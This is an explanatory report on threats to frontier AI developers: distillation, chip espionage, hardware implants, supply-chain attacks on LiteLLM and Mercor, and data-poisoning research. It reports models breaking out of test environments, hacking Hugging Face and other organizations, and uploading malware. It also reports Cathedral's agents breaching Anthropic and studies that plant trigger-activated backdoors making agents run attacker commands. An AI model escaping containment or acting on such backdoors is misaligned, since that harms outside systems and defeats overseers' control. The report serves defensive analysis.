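A company's simplest defense is to check who its customers are. Anthropic has tightened verification for students, security researchers and startups, the account types it says distillers exploited most. But a large gray market in China helps customers get around such checks. According to Lawfare, intermediaries produce false identity documents and, where those fail, recruit people in low-income countries to pass the checks in person. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* describes resellers who keep prices low partly by collecting their users' prompts and Claude's replies and selling them as training data. A developer could therefore buy distillation data without querying the model. Most of the resellers' customers are students, professors and programmers who have no other way to use the model, so closing these routes mainly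 affects people who aren't distilling it.

Pattern detection compares activity across many accounts to find signs of distillation, such as shared payment details, synchronized timing, new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and thousands of near-identical prompts about one skill. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated requests to hide it. This defense can wrongly flag honest customers whose activity looks similar, such as a company testing the model on a large set of questions.

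Hiding a model's reasoning denies rivals the most useful data, but it also prevents users from seeing how the model reached an answer and deprives researchers of evidence about how models think. Lambert notes that early academic work on reasoning relied on Google's Gemini, before Google hid its reasoning, probably for fear of distillation. Rivals may also be able to recover hidden reasoning. In August, independent researchers reported that they had done so with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The same attacks no longer worked after the companies acknowledged the reports.

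Each company sees only its own part of a campaign spread over several providers, so companies need to share what they find. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI shared its findings with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, and with the government. SecureWorld observes that the agencies called for more sharing without saying who would organize it or what legal protection the companies would have. Competitors who agree on which customers to refuse could face antitrust claims. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) proposes a narrow legal exemption for this kind of coordination.

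The most contentious defense is to alter the answers that suspected distillers receive. The agencies recommend that companies give them shallower reasoning, different but correct reasoning, or a varied style, without telling them. A distiller who knew about the change would switch to another account. The agencies say companies should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any such changes, which assumes that companies can distinguish these people from distillers.

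Even an accurate detector would make many mistakes, because distillers are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts and 25,000 of them belong to a campaign. A detector that catches 90% of the campaign and wrongly flags one honest account in 200 would flag 22,500 campaign accounts and almost 50,000 honest ones. An honest customer can complain if the company closes their account, but one who quietly receives worse answers may ship faulty software or make a bad decision without learning why. Changing the style of answers does much less harm than making their reasoning shallower, so a company acting on suspicion alone should change only the style and reserve other changes for accounts it has investigated.

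A company could also stop selling outside developers direct access to its best models and offer those models only through its own products. Lambert doubts that any leading company would give up this business.

### Whether distillation is theft

Kratsios himself has called legitimate distillation a vital part of creating open models. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". When asked whether his company xAI had done this to OpenAI, he answered "Partly". According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nvidia built its Nemotron models largely on the output of Chinese open models. AI companies' terms of service usually forbid customers to use a model's answers to build competing models, but the companies have rarely enforced this. Authors, artists and news organizations are suing American AI companies for training on their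 work without permission.

Sokhansanj reviews the kinds of intellectual property that distillation might infringe. Copyright protects the model's code, which a distiller never sees, and generally doesn't protect machine-written text. Distillation does not copy a patented invention. A trade secret has to be secret, but anyone with an account can read the model's answers. In the closest precedent, *Compulife v. Newman*, the court let a claim proceed over the mass copying of insurance quotes from a public website, but that case involved a private database and alleged copying of code.

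This argument is weaker for hidden reasoning. Sokhansanj accepted that the case would be different if distillers could obtain full private reasoning, but wrote in July that there was no evidence this was happening. In September, Anthropic reported that Moonshot had got Claude to turn saved records back into complete reasoning, and OpenAI reported similar attempts. A company that encrypts its model's reasoning has taken an obvious step to keep it secret, so a trade-secret claim over it now looks plausible, though no court has tested one.

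Using false accounts is the other clear wrong. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, does not normally cover someone who only breaks a website's terms. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the law to cover getting information a person is not allowed to access, but not misusing information they are allowed to access. But a firm that uses false identities to return after a company has shut it out is closer to the defendants in *United States v. Cuomo*, who used other people's credentials to get records from a public state website. An appeals court upheld their convictions.

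Scale increases the harm, but even 28 million honest purchases would not be theft. The alleged campaigns differ because they involved deception about who was buying and, in some cases, extraction of material the company never offered for sale, so "fraud" describes the accusations better than "model theft". The wording matters because a law that treated the answers themselves as stolen property could also reach American startups and universities that train on them openly.

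### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on distillation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced in the House on April 15, 2026, goes furthest. It would require the government to assess extraction campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on April 22. Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it on November 15, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Existing export controls do not cover unauthorized distillation (Osmonbekov 2026, Fortune).

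A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed on October 22. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define a distillation attack, distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open models, and write voluntary standards for preventing it. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor, told Johnson that rivals can stay six to 12 months behind American companies while spending 5% to 10% as much (*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The institute would have 180 days to start working with companies, but MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* notes that the bill sets no separate deadline for developing the standards. The bill went to the House science committee.

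Neither bill was among the three China measures that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach to the annual defense bill. The three measures concern chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation, since a firm needs chips to train on the outputs it collects. But if Lambert is right that firms distill partly because they lack chips, tighter controls would also give them more reason to distill.

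## Threats to chips and data centers

A rival that copies a model's weights or distills its answers still needs chips to use them, so the methods for making those chips are worth stealing. The chips and data centers are also targets for sabotage.

### From design software to the power supply

Engineers lay out a chip with specialized design software. A factory then builds it in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine prints the finest circuit patterns with light, and other machines coat, etch and clean the wafer between printings. A packaging plant joins the finished chip to high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that feed the processor data quickly. Assemblers build the packages into servers, and a data center connects, cools and powers thousands of them.

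| Stage | Suppliers | Main reasons to target it |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Three dominate: Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA | Tampering: an altered tool could change many companies' chips |
| Chip design | A few, led by Nvidia | Theft of designs |
| EUV lithography | One: ASML | Theft of machine designs; disruption of deliveries and repairs |
| Other factory machines | A handful, including Tokyo Electron | Theft: suppliers learn their customers' methods |
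| Advanced fabrication | TSMC makes most AI chips | Theft of production recipes; disruption, since a factory takes years to replace |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three: SK hynix, Samsung and Micron | Theft of production recipes; disruption |
| Advanced packaging | A few, led by TSMC | Disruption; tampering |
| Server assembly | Several, including Foxconn | Tampering with parts or built-in software |
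| Networking | Many | Tampering; loss of supply |
| Cooling and power | Many, but large transformers can take years to arrive | Disruption, sometimes by remote control |

ASML, TSMC and the three memory makers are the most clearly critical suppliers. Having so few suppliers makes disruption more damaging. It also makes theft more rewarding, because a country that can't buy a product has to learn to make it. Servers, cables and cooling equipment pose a different risk, because a data center can replace most of their suppliers but has too many to know them all well.

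### Stolen chipmaking secrets

The best-known recent theft involved TSMC's 2-nanometer process, one of its most advanced manufacturing methods. Chen Li-ming left an engineering unit at TSMC for the marketing division of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, whose Japanese parent is one of the biggest makers of chipmaking tools. Prosecutors said that between late 2023 and mid-2025 he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information, including details of the etching equipment used for 2-nanometer chips. Taipei Times' *Offenders sentenced up to 10 years for spying on TSMC* (2026) reported that TSMC noticed irregularities during an internal investigation and went to the authorities on July 8, 2025.

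In April 2026 Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three other former TSMC engineers to six, three and two years. It fined Tokyo Electron Taiwan NT$150 million (about $4.7 million), suspended on condition that the company pay the same sum to TSMC and the treasury. The Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen and one other engineer on July 30, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. The case included Taiwan's first indictment of a company under its National Security Act over leaked "national core key technologies".

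Investigators found TSMC secrets still in the cloud storage of Tokyo Electron's subsidiary. Tokyo Electron said in 2025 that it had no evidence that the 2-nanometer technology had reached third parties. After the verdict, it said that neither the investigation nor the ruling had found organized involvement by the company, according to 魏 in *台積洩密案判決出爐 東京威力科創遭罰1.5億元*. The judge said Chen mainly wanted to improve his own performance at work, according to Newsday.

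There is no public evidence that a foreign intelligence service was involved, but the case is still a warning to companies that focus on their own staff. Equipment makers have good reasons to ask how a customer uses their machines, so a spy working for one of them could ask the same questions Chen asked.

South Korea has a longer record of such cases. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China linked to three quarters of Korea’s chip tech leaks* counted 24 cases with 90 defendants in court rulings from the past 20 years. China was the destination in 18 of the cases. Just under half the defendants went to prison, for an average of about two years and seven months.

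Many of the Korean cases concern memory, which matters to AI because a manufacturer needs to be able to make advanced memory chips before it can stack them into high-bandwidth memory. In April 2026 a Korean court sentenced a former Samsung engineer, identified only as Kim, to more than six years in prison for leaking memory technology to the Chinese chipmaker ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak*. The same week another court sentenced a 56-year-old former Samsung researcher to seven years. Prosecutors said CXMT had paid him about 2.9 billion won ($1.96 million) over six years, according to Reuters' *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). Authorities said the leaks in his case helped China develop high-bandwidth memory. CXMT did not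 immediately respond to requests for comment on either case.

Some thefts needed little technology. In 2019 an employee of Mujin Electronics, a supplier to SK hynix, entered an SK hynix plant with a USB drive in a sock and saved images of production recipes from a cleaning machine's control screen. The recipes went by email to a CXMT employee. In a separate case, a former SK hynix employee who had worked at the company's office in China printed or photographed confidential documents, according to Evertiq's *Former SK hynix employee jailed for leaking information* (2026). While looking for a new job, including at Huawei's chip unit, the employee leaked image sensor secrets to Chinese companies. The Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence (Wang, *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*, 2026).

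In what appears to be the same case, SK hynix had blocked USB drives but had nothing to stop people from photographing their screens. Network monitoring can't detect such photographs. Chipmakers can ban phones from sensitive areas and mark each screen with its user's name so that a leaked photograph can be traced.

A Dutch case has the clearest link to an intelligence service. In July 2025 a court sentenced a former employee of ASML and the chipmaker NXP to three years for stealing technical information and sharing it with a contact in Russia. IO+'s *Industrial espionage* (2026) reports that prosecutors said he had also been in contact with the FSB, Russia's security service.

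A more serious suspicion about ASML remains unproven. In June 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told ASML executives that an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML denied that one had reached the country.

### Altered firmware, malicious parts and side channels

Firmware is the built-in software that runs before a device's operating system starts. An attacker who alters it can control a server in ways that ordinary security software doesn't detect, and reinstalling the operating system may not remove the change. An attacker could also add or change a physical part. Tampering earlier in production affects more machines but is harder to aim at one company. For example, altering a chip design could affect thousands of buyers, while intercepting a shipment affects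 only the buyer it was meant for.

Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, describe National Security Agency staff intercepting network equipment in transit, fitting it with surveillance tools and sending it on. The evidence for the most famous claim of Chinese hardware tampering is much weaker. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on server boards made by Supermicro, an American company. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, China's foreign ministry said China was also a victim of supply-chain tampering, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

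Attackers can also extract information from a chip without altering it. Side channels are signals, such as power use, radio emissions or the time a calculation takes, that reveal something about the data a chip is processing. Many side-channel attacks require the attacker to measure the device in a laboratory while it runs. Attacks that rely on timing or shared memory are more relevant to cloud computing, where two customers may use the same machine.

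### The Sorbonne hardware implant

In October 2025, researchers at Sorbonne University showed that a hidden change to a device's hardware could leak an AI model. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo et al., 2025) describes an attack on a small wireless device that runs a model, such as a smart camera, in which a dishonest designer or factory adds a few circuits to the device. These circuits read the model's weights from memory and hide one byte of them in the opening signal of every Wi-Fi transmission. Ordinary receivers use that signal to synchronize and then discard it, but the attacker's receiver, which must be within Wi-Fi range, records it.

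The researchers built the sender and the receiver from two programmable radio boards. The implant added about 1% to the logic circuits in use and did not measurably affect normal communication. It leaked about 3,105 bytes per second, so the largest model tested, a 22-megabyte image classifier, took just under two hours to leak. With a strong signal, one pass copied every model without loss of accuracy. With a signal near the minimum for fast Wi-Fi, the attacker needed up to nine passes to correct the errors, or about 18 hours for the largest model.

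The prototype differed greatly from a data center. Its boards were too small to hold an AI chip, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside. They also assumed that the attacker already knew the model's structure. At the speed they measured, leaking a 2-terabyte frontier model would take more than 20 years, or about 15 months if the model were compressed 16-fold. AI servers also communicate mainly over cables, so an implant would have to hide data in outgoing network traffic, which a company can limit and inspect.

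An encryption key is much easier to steal. At the same speed, a 32-byte key would leak in about a hundredth of a second. Earlier implants of this kind mostly targeted keys. A stolen key could decrypt a copy of the weights that the attacker obtained some other way, so a company that relies on encrypted processing to protect its weights depends on the security of the chips that hold the keys.

The findings on detection apply more directly to data centers. To check a chip for hidden circuits, a buyer usually needs its original design or a chip known to be clean, and has neither. Taking a chip apart layer by layer destroys it. Barbaza and colleagues say that an AI detector trained on known hidden channels can catch channels of the same type, but would be unreliable against a new type.

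### Equipment and people inside the data center

Most servers contain a remote management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians restart the machine, change its settings or update its firmware from elsewhere. It works even when the main computer is off, so an intruder who controls it can do almost anything that someone standing at the rack could. In June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added a flaw in AMI's management software, which several server makers use, to its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting. Operators can keep these controllers on a separate network with no route to the internet.

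Contractors install and repair a data center's power, cooling and cabling. A building is easier to tamper with during construction, when many companies' workers come and go before the final guards, cameras and locks are in place. In a shared building, another tenant's staff and visitors may have a legitimate reason to be a few meters from an AI company's servers. Locked cages keep them from the machines, but the tenants still share power, cooling and delivery areas. A company that rents a whole building avoids this risk but still depends on the landlord's staff.

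Power equipment matters because many modern devices have a network connection that their maker can use. In 2024, Deye used such a connection to shut down inverters it had made. On August 26, 2026, President Trump signed an order letting the Energy Department block or set conditions on purchases of foreign-made grid equipment that it considers a security risk. The order also covers firmware, maintenance services and remote access. National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026) notes that the order links grid security to AI data centers and does not ban all foreign equipment.

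The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic equipment sold in the United States, has stopped approving new foreign-made grid-connected inverters unless the maker obtains an exemption by committing to move production to the United States. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) describes another rule, in force since October 13, against devices with certain components from companies on the FCC's list of security risks. The FCC has no central list where buyers can look up the companies whose components trigger the rule.

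U.S. restrictions may next extend to data center equipment. In August, *Trump Admin Prepares Massive Ban On Chinese Data Center Tech* (Leong, 2026) reported a draft ban on Chinese servers, storage and optical transceivers, which turn data into light and back. Officials fear the equipment could allow hidden access or carry malware. *Administration Weighs Ban on Chinese Data Center Equipment in Critical U.S. Infrastructure* (The Yeshiva World) reports that cooling fans and power meters are also under examination. China's embassy said Beijing would take "all necessary measures" in response to sanctions.

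Quinn's *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers* finds that the security concern is real but much narrower than the proposed rule. Chinese companies lead in finished transceivers, and Zhongji Innolight alone holds about 27% of the world market. These companies depend on Western companies for some parts, while the West depends on China for raw materials. Chinese officials have already raised the possibility of restricting rare-earth exports after an earlier ban. A rule meant to prevent tampering could therefore increase the risk of supply disruption.

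Grid companies make a similar objection to the power order. *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026) reports that they support its aim but want restrictions based on what equipment can do, not where it comes from. They have a financial interest in cheaper equipment, but their argument is sound for equipment that cannot communicate, such as a plain steel frame. Origin still matters for a connected inverter, because the maker's government may be able to force the maker to misuse its access. Hackers could also take over the connection of a maker from a friendly country, so buyers need to control remote access whatever the country of origin.

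### Sites abroad

A data center abroad depends on the host country's electricity, police and politics, and sometimes on its air defenses. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed close enough to damage a site in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting, according to FOX LA's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers expose cloud industry’s vulnerability*. The company told customers to move their work to other regions.

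The AWS facilities hit by Iranian strikes were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers' data was permanently lost. Cloud companies group data centers so that one can take over when another fails, but this helps less when an attack damages several in the same area at once.

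The strikes complicate the advice to keep few copies of a model's weights, because a company needs at least one backup outside any region that a single conflict could reach. It can encrypt that backup and store the key elsewhere. It can also keep its newest weights out of exposed sites and run older or smaller models there, but this slows service for nearby customers and makes less use of the cheap power and investment that draw companies to the Gulf.

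### Checking, inspecting and replacing hardware

Supplier checks start with ownership, but it is more useful to know who can update a device after installation and who can connect to it. A buyer can require suppliers to disclose subcontractors and report break-ins, and can refuse equipment that needs a permanent connection to its maker. It can also order through several channels without saying which machines will hold sensitive models, so a tamperer doesn't know which shipment to intercept.

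Hardware attestation lets a machine prove what firmware it is running. A chip with a secret key installed at the factory computes a digital fingerprint of the firmware at startup and signs it. A separate system checks that the fingerprint matches that of the approved version before sending the machine any model weights. This catches firmware altered after manufacture. It doesn't catch hidden circuits or malicious firmware that the manufacturer approved, so the buyer still has to trust the manufacturer.

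Physical inspection works best against widespread tampering. Suppose a company buys 10,000 servers and an inspector always recognizes an altered one. If 1% are altered, inspecting 300 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one server is altered, inspecting 300 gives a 3% chance of finding it. A careful intelligence service would alter very few machines, so inspectors should concentrate on servers that will hold model weights or cryptographic keys.

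Spare parts reduce the harm from disruption. Chips and cables are fairly easy to stockpile, but large transformers are expensive, heavy and slow to replace. Spares kept in the same building would not survive the kind of strike that hit Amazon's sites.

### Whether data centers could withstand a top state attacker

Thiergart said in May 2025 that frontier AI companies were not protected against a state that made them a priority target. By her own estimate, most were finishing RAND's second security level or approaching the third. Gekker and colleagues concluded in 2026 that no company can handle the threat from states alone. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, though RAND disclosed this and had independent reviewers check for bias.

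Iran's drones put commercial data centers out of service for months, which is direct evidence that physical attacks can disrupt them. The fences and guards at these sites were not designed to stop drones. A remote site in a well-defended country is harder to attack, but its power supply may still be exposed.

No public test has measured whether a top state team could steal from a frontier data center. RAND's scores favor such a team on most physical and supplier routes, but only against a victim with basic security. An altered chip or a bribed technician would give the team a way in, but it would still have to get terabytes of weights out unnoticed. Theft of weights by these routes is therefore plausible but unproven, and the case is stronger for theft of keys, passwords and short documents.

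Sabotage may be the hardest threat to defend against, because it doesn't require sending data out, so limits on outgoing data don't help. Thiergart warned that a hidden attack might weaken a training run only gradually and so be hard to tell from an ordinary engineering problem. One way to look for sabotage is to repeat a sample of calculations on another supplier's chips and investigate differences too large to be rounding errors. This takes extra computing power and fails if the attacker has tampered with both suppliers' chips in the same way.

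## Threats through software, training data and outside vendors

A frontier developer depends on outsiders for more than chips and power. It builds its products with free software written by strangers, trains its models on text from the open web, and pays other firms to produce data and test models. Most of these suppliers need some access to the developer's systems or secrets to do their work, so an intruder who breaks into one of them may get the same access without attacking the developer.

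| What the company uses | What it can reach | What an intruder could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source packages (free code that programmers add to their own) | Every machine that runs them | Passwords and access keys stored on those machines |
| Model-sharing platforms | The computers of people who download from them | A way to send altered models or data to many companies at once |
| Cloud services | Stored data and the servers that run the models | The data, or computing power at the victim's expense |
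| Data-labeling firms | Sample questions, model answers and grading instructions | Evidence of what the company is training its models to do, and a chance to alter it |
| Outside evaluators | Models before their release | Early use of those models |
| AI coding agents | Source code and any accounts their users connect | The power to change code as if the intruder were an employee |

### The LiteLLM package and Mercor

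LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models through one interface. It gets about 23 million downloads a week, according to the security firm Socket (cited in Help Net Security, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, 2026). On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The code collected login details from machines that installed it. PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes.

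In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), traced the attack on LiteLLM to Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws. Attackers had tampered with Trivy a few days earlier, and LiteLLM's build system automatically fetched the current version. The system ran Trivy in the same environment as the steps that publish new releases, where the publishing passwords were permanently stored, so the altered scanner could read them.

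One victim was Mercor, a startup that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion gang Lapsus$ said it had Mercor's data and posted samples. Nolan reported a claim that up to four terabytes were stolen, including source code, while Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reported a claim of hundreds of gigabytes. Mercor has not publicly confirmed either figure.

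Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a breach that may have exposed AI companies' training methods as well as personal data (The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026)). OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor while it checked whether the breach had exposed its own datasets, and said its users' data was not affected (Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach*). By late April Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, some over contractors' interview recordings and facial data. It told The Wall Street Journal that it strongly disputed the suits' "speculative claims" (PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026)).

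If the thieves did get project files, an AI company's loss could be serious even though its own network was not breached. Instructions to data workers show which abilities the company is trying to improve and how it judges answers, both of which are part of its post-training recipe. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* attributes outsiders' access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model to knowledge from the Mercor breach. That is a press account, and no company has published evidence for each step between the breach and the access.

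Researchers link the March attack to TeamPCP, a criminal group that has said it wants to work with extortion gangs. Australian police have since charged two men they say are members. An intelligence service could still buy what criminals stole or use the same method. In August the security firm Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive from the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco.

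### The second LiteLLM attack

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, but on October 21 attackers used that process to publish another malicious version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), by two LiteLLM employees, is an unusually frank account of how it happened.

On May 27 someone at the company accidentally posted a file containing a secret key on a public website. The company noticed, removed the file and decided to cancel the exposed keys, but never canceled that one. The key gave access to an internal platform where AI coding agents propose changes to the company's software. To let the agents do this, staff had given the platform an access token from the account of an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization, where the company keeps its code. The token had an owner's full powers, and GitHub did not require a second login check to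 use it.

An attacker used the key to take the token on October 10, which was 136 days after the mistake. The attacker then collected tokens belonging to two engineers and tried to redirect the release system to a look-alike copy of the code. Rules requiring reviewer approval blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off. Releases normally also needed approval from an account tied to one computer in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed this requirement so that any two engineers could approve urgent fixes, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens.

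The malicious package stayed on PyPI for nearly two hours. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate by the cloud security firm Wiz that it was downloaded about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz said this matched a known type of crime in which thieves run AI services at their victims' expense. No organization has publicly confirmed a breach from the October release, and nobody has publicly identified the attacker.

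Through the coding platform, a forgotten key gave control of all the company's code. An AI agent that proposes changes needs permission only to propose them, and it should have its own account. The specialists Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked permission rules for AI agents third in importance across all of AI security.

### Cathedral and Anthropic's business software

Also in October, Anthropic learned that Cathedral, a startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, had reached its internal data through other companies' products. Cathedral was testing Anthropic's systems under a program that pays researchers for finding flaws. Its staff tried for several days to break in and failed. In under 12 hours, its AI agents then found a way in through flaws in business software that Anthropic and many other companies use, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims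 it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages, including messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day.

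Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and broke the program's rules by not disclosing everything it did. According to Inc. Russia, citing The Washington Post, Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Each company stands to gain from its version, since Cathedral sells security services to the US government and Anthropic was preparing to go public. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He also said Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

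Anthropic's assurance about weights and code is important but covers only part of what a spy would want, because algorithmic insights often appear in chat messages and meeting notes. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* reports that a senior Trump administration official warned that foreign intelligence services could exploit similar weaknesses. There is no sign that anyone but Cathedral used these flaws. Anthropic took the affected services offline until the vendors confirmed that they had fixed their code, which Anthropic could not have done itself.

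### Hugging Face and outside evaluators

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI models had broken out of a test environment and accessed Hugging Face's servers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. The incident shows that a determined attacker can get into a platform that much of the AI industry relies on, although it was not espionage, since no foreign government had sent the models. A spy who could replace a popular model's files there might reach everyone who downloaded them afterwards.

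OpenAI called the break-in a "significant security incident". A lawsuit filed in September seeks a court order to stop the company's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

The disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests, and it found that its models had entered three real organizations' systems. According to The Record, Anthropic said a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that helped run the tests, had left the test machines open to the internet. In one case a model uploaded malware to a public download platform. Government Technology reports that 15 systems downloaded it in about an hour, though one belonged to a security company that routinely collects such files for analysis. The damage in these cases was to outside systems, but the same open connection could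 have let an intruder in, and evaluators often work with unreleased models.

### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

A supplier's weakness can also damage the model itself. If enough training documents pair an unusual phrase with a particular response, the phrase becomes a trigger for that response. The model behaves normally without the phrase, so ordinary tests don't detect the problem.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each pairing a trigger phrase with random text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every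 size produced gibberish when given the trigger. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of their training data.

This result undermined the assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models safer. But the backdoor only made the model produce nonsense, and the team did not test whether it would survive post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

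A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more dangerous planted behavior, downloading and running a program of the attacker's choosing, would survive post-training. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, trained models of three sizes on it, and then used entirely clean post-training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. They tried two triggers, a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, and ordinary file locations that contain a company's name. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

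| Model size | Ordinary file location | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The ordinary trigger is more worrying because the victim's own computers supply it. The poisoned models also scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests, and they almost never issued the command in response to normal requests without a trigger.

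The attack needed far more poison than the earlier one, though. By Hu and colleagues' figures, 0.1% of the dataset is about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues used. With only 2,500 documents, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string. That result comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8%, so it shows a slight backdoor effect, not a reliable attack. Larger models were more vulnerable, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to test models that large.

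Attackers can also poison a model during post-training, through the examples and ratings that companies buy from data-labeling firms. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. When they poisoned only the first stage, in which the model copies example answers, later training on clean human preference data removed nearly all the effect. Poisoning 5% of the ratings used in a common form of that later training also failed when the first stage was clean. The attack worked when they poisoned both stages. A company that tests each supplier's data separately could therefore approve two batches that are dangerous in combination.

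Sanderson and colleagues found that clean training can switch off a backdoor, which seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' result. A likely explanation is that preference training directly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which is the behavior Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor altered, while Hu and colleagues' clean training did not target the link between a file location and a command.

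### Defenses for software and vendors

Pinning means telling a build system to use one exact, previously checked version of each package. Users of LiteLLM's official server image escaped the March attack because the image pinned its dependencies, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. Pinning doesn't protect anyone who updates to a bad version, so after March LiteLLM also planned to wait before adopting new releases. A one-day wait would have protected users from both malicious LiteLLM releases, because each came down within three hours. But waiting also delays security fixes, and LiteLLM says that attackers with AI agents can use a public fix to work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. A sensible rule is to wait on routine updates but install urgent fixes as soon as their publisher has been checked.

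A digital signature shows that a package came from its developer's release system and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the code was free of malware before it was signed. In October, signatures gave no protection because, in LiteLLM's words, its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malware.

Isolated build systems run each step, such as testing or publishing, in its own environment with only the passwords it needs, and replace permanent passwords with ones that expire quickly. This would have kept the scanner away from the publishing passwords in March. The protection failed in October because the attacker held an owner's token and could change the rules. A company can reduce that risk by keeping owner accounts out of all automated tools and requiring a physical device for any change to the release rules.

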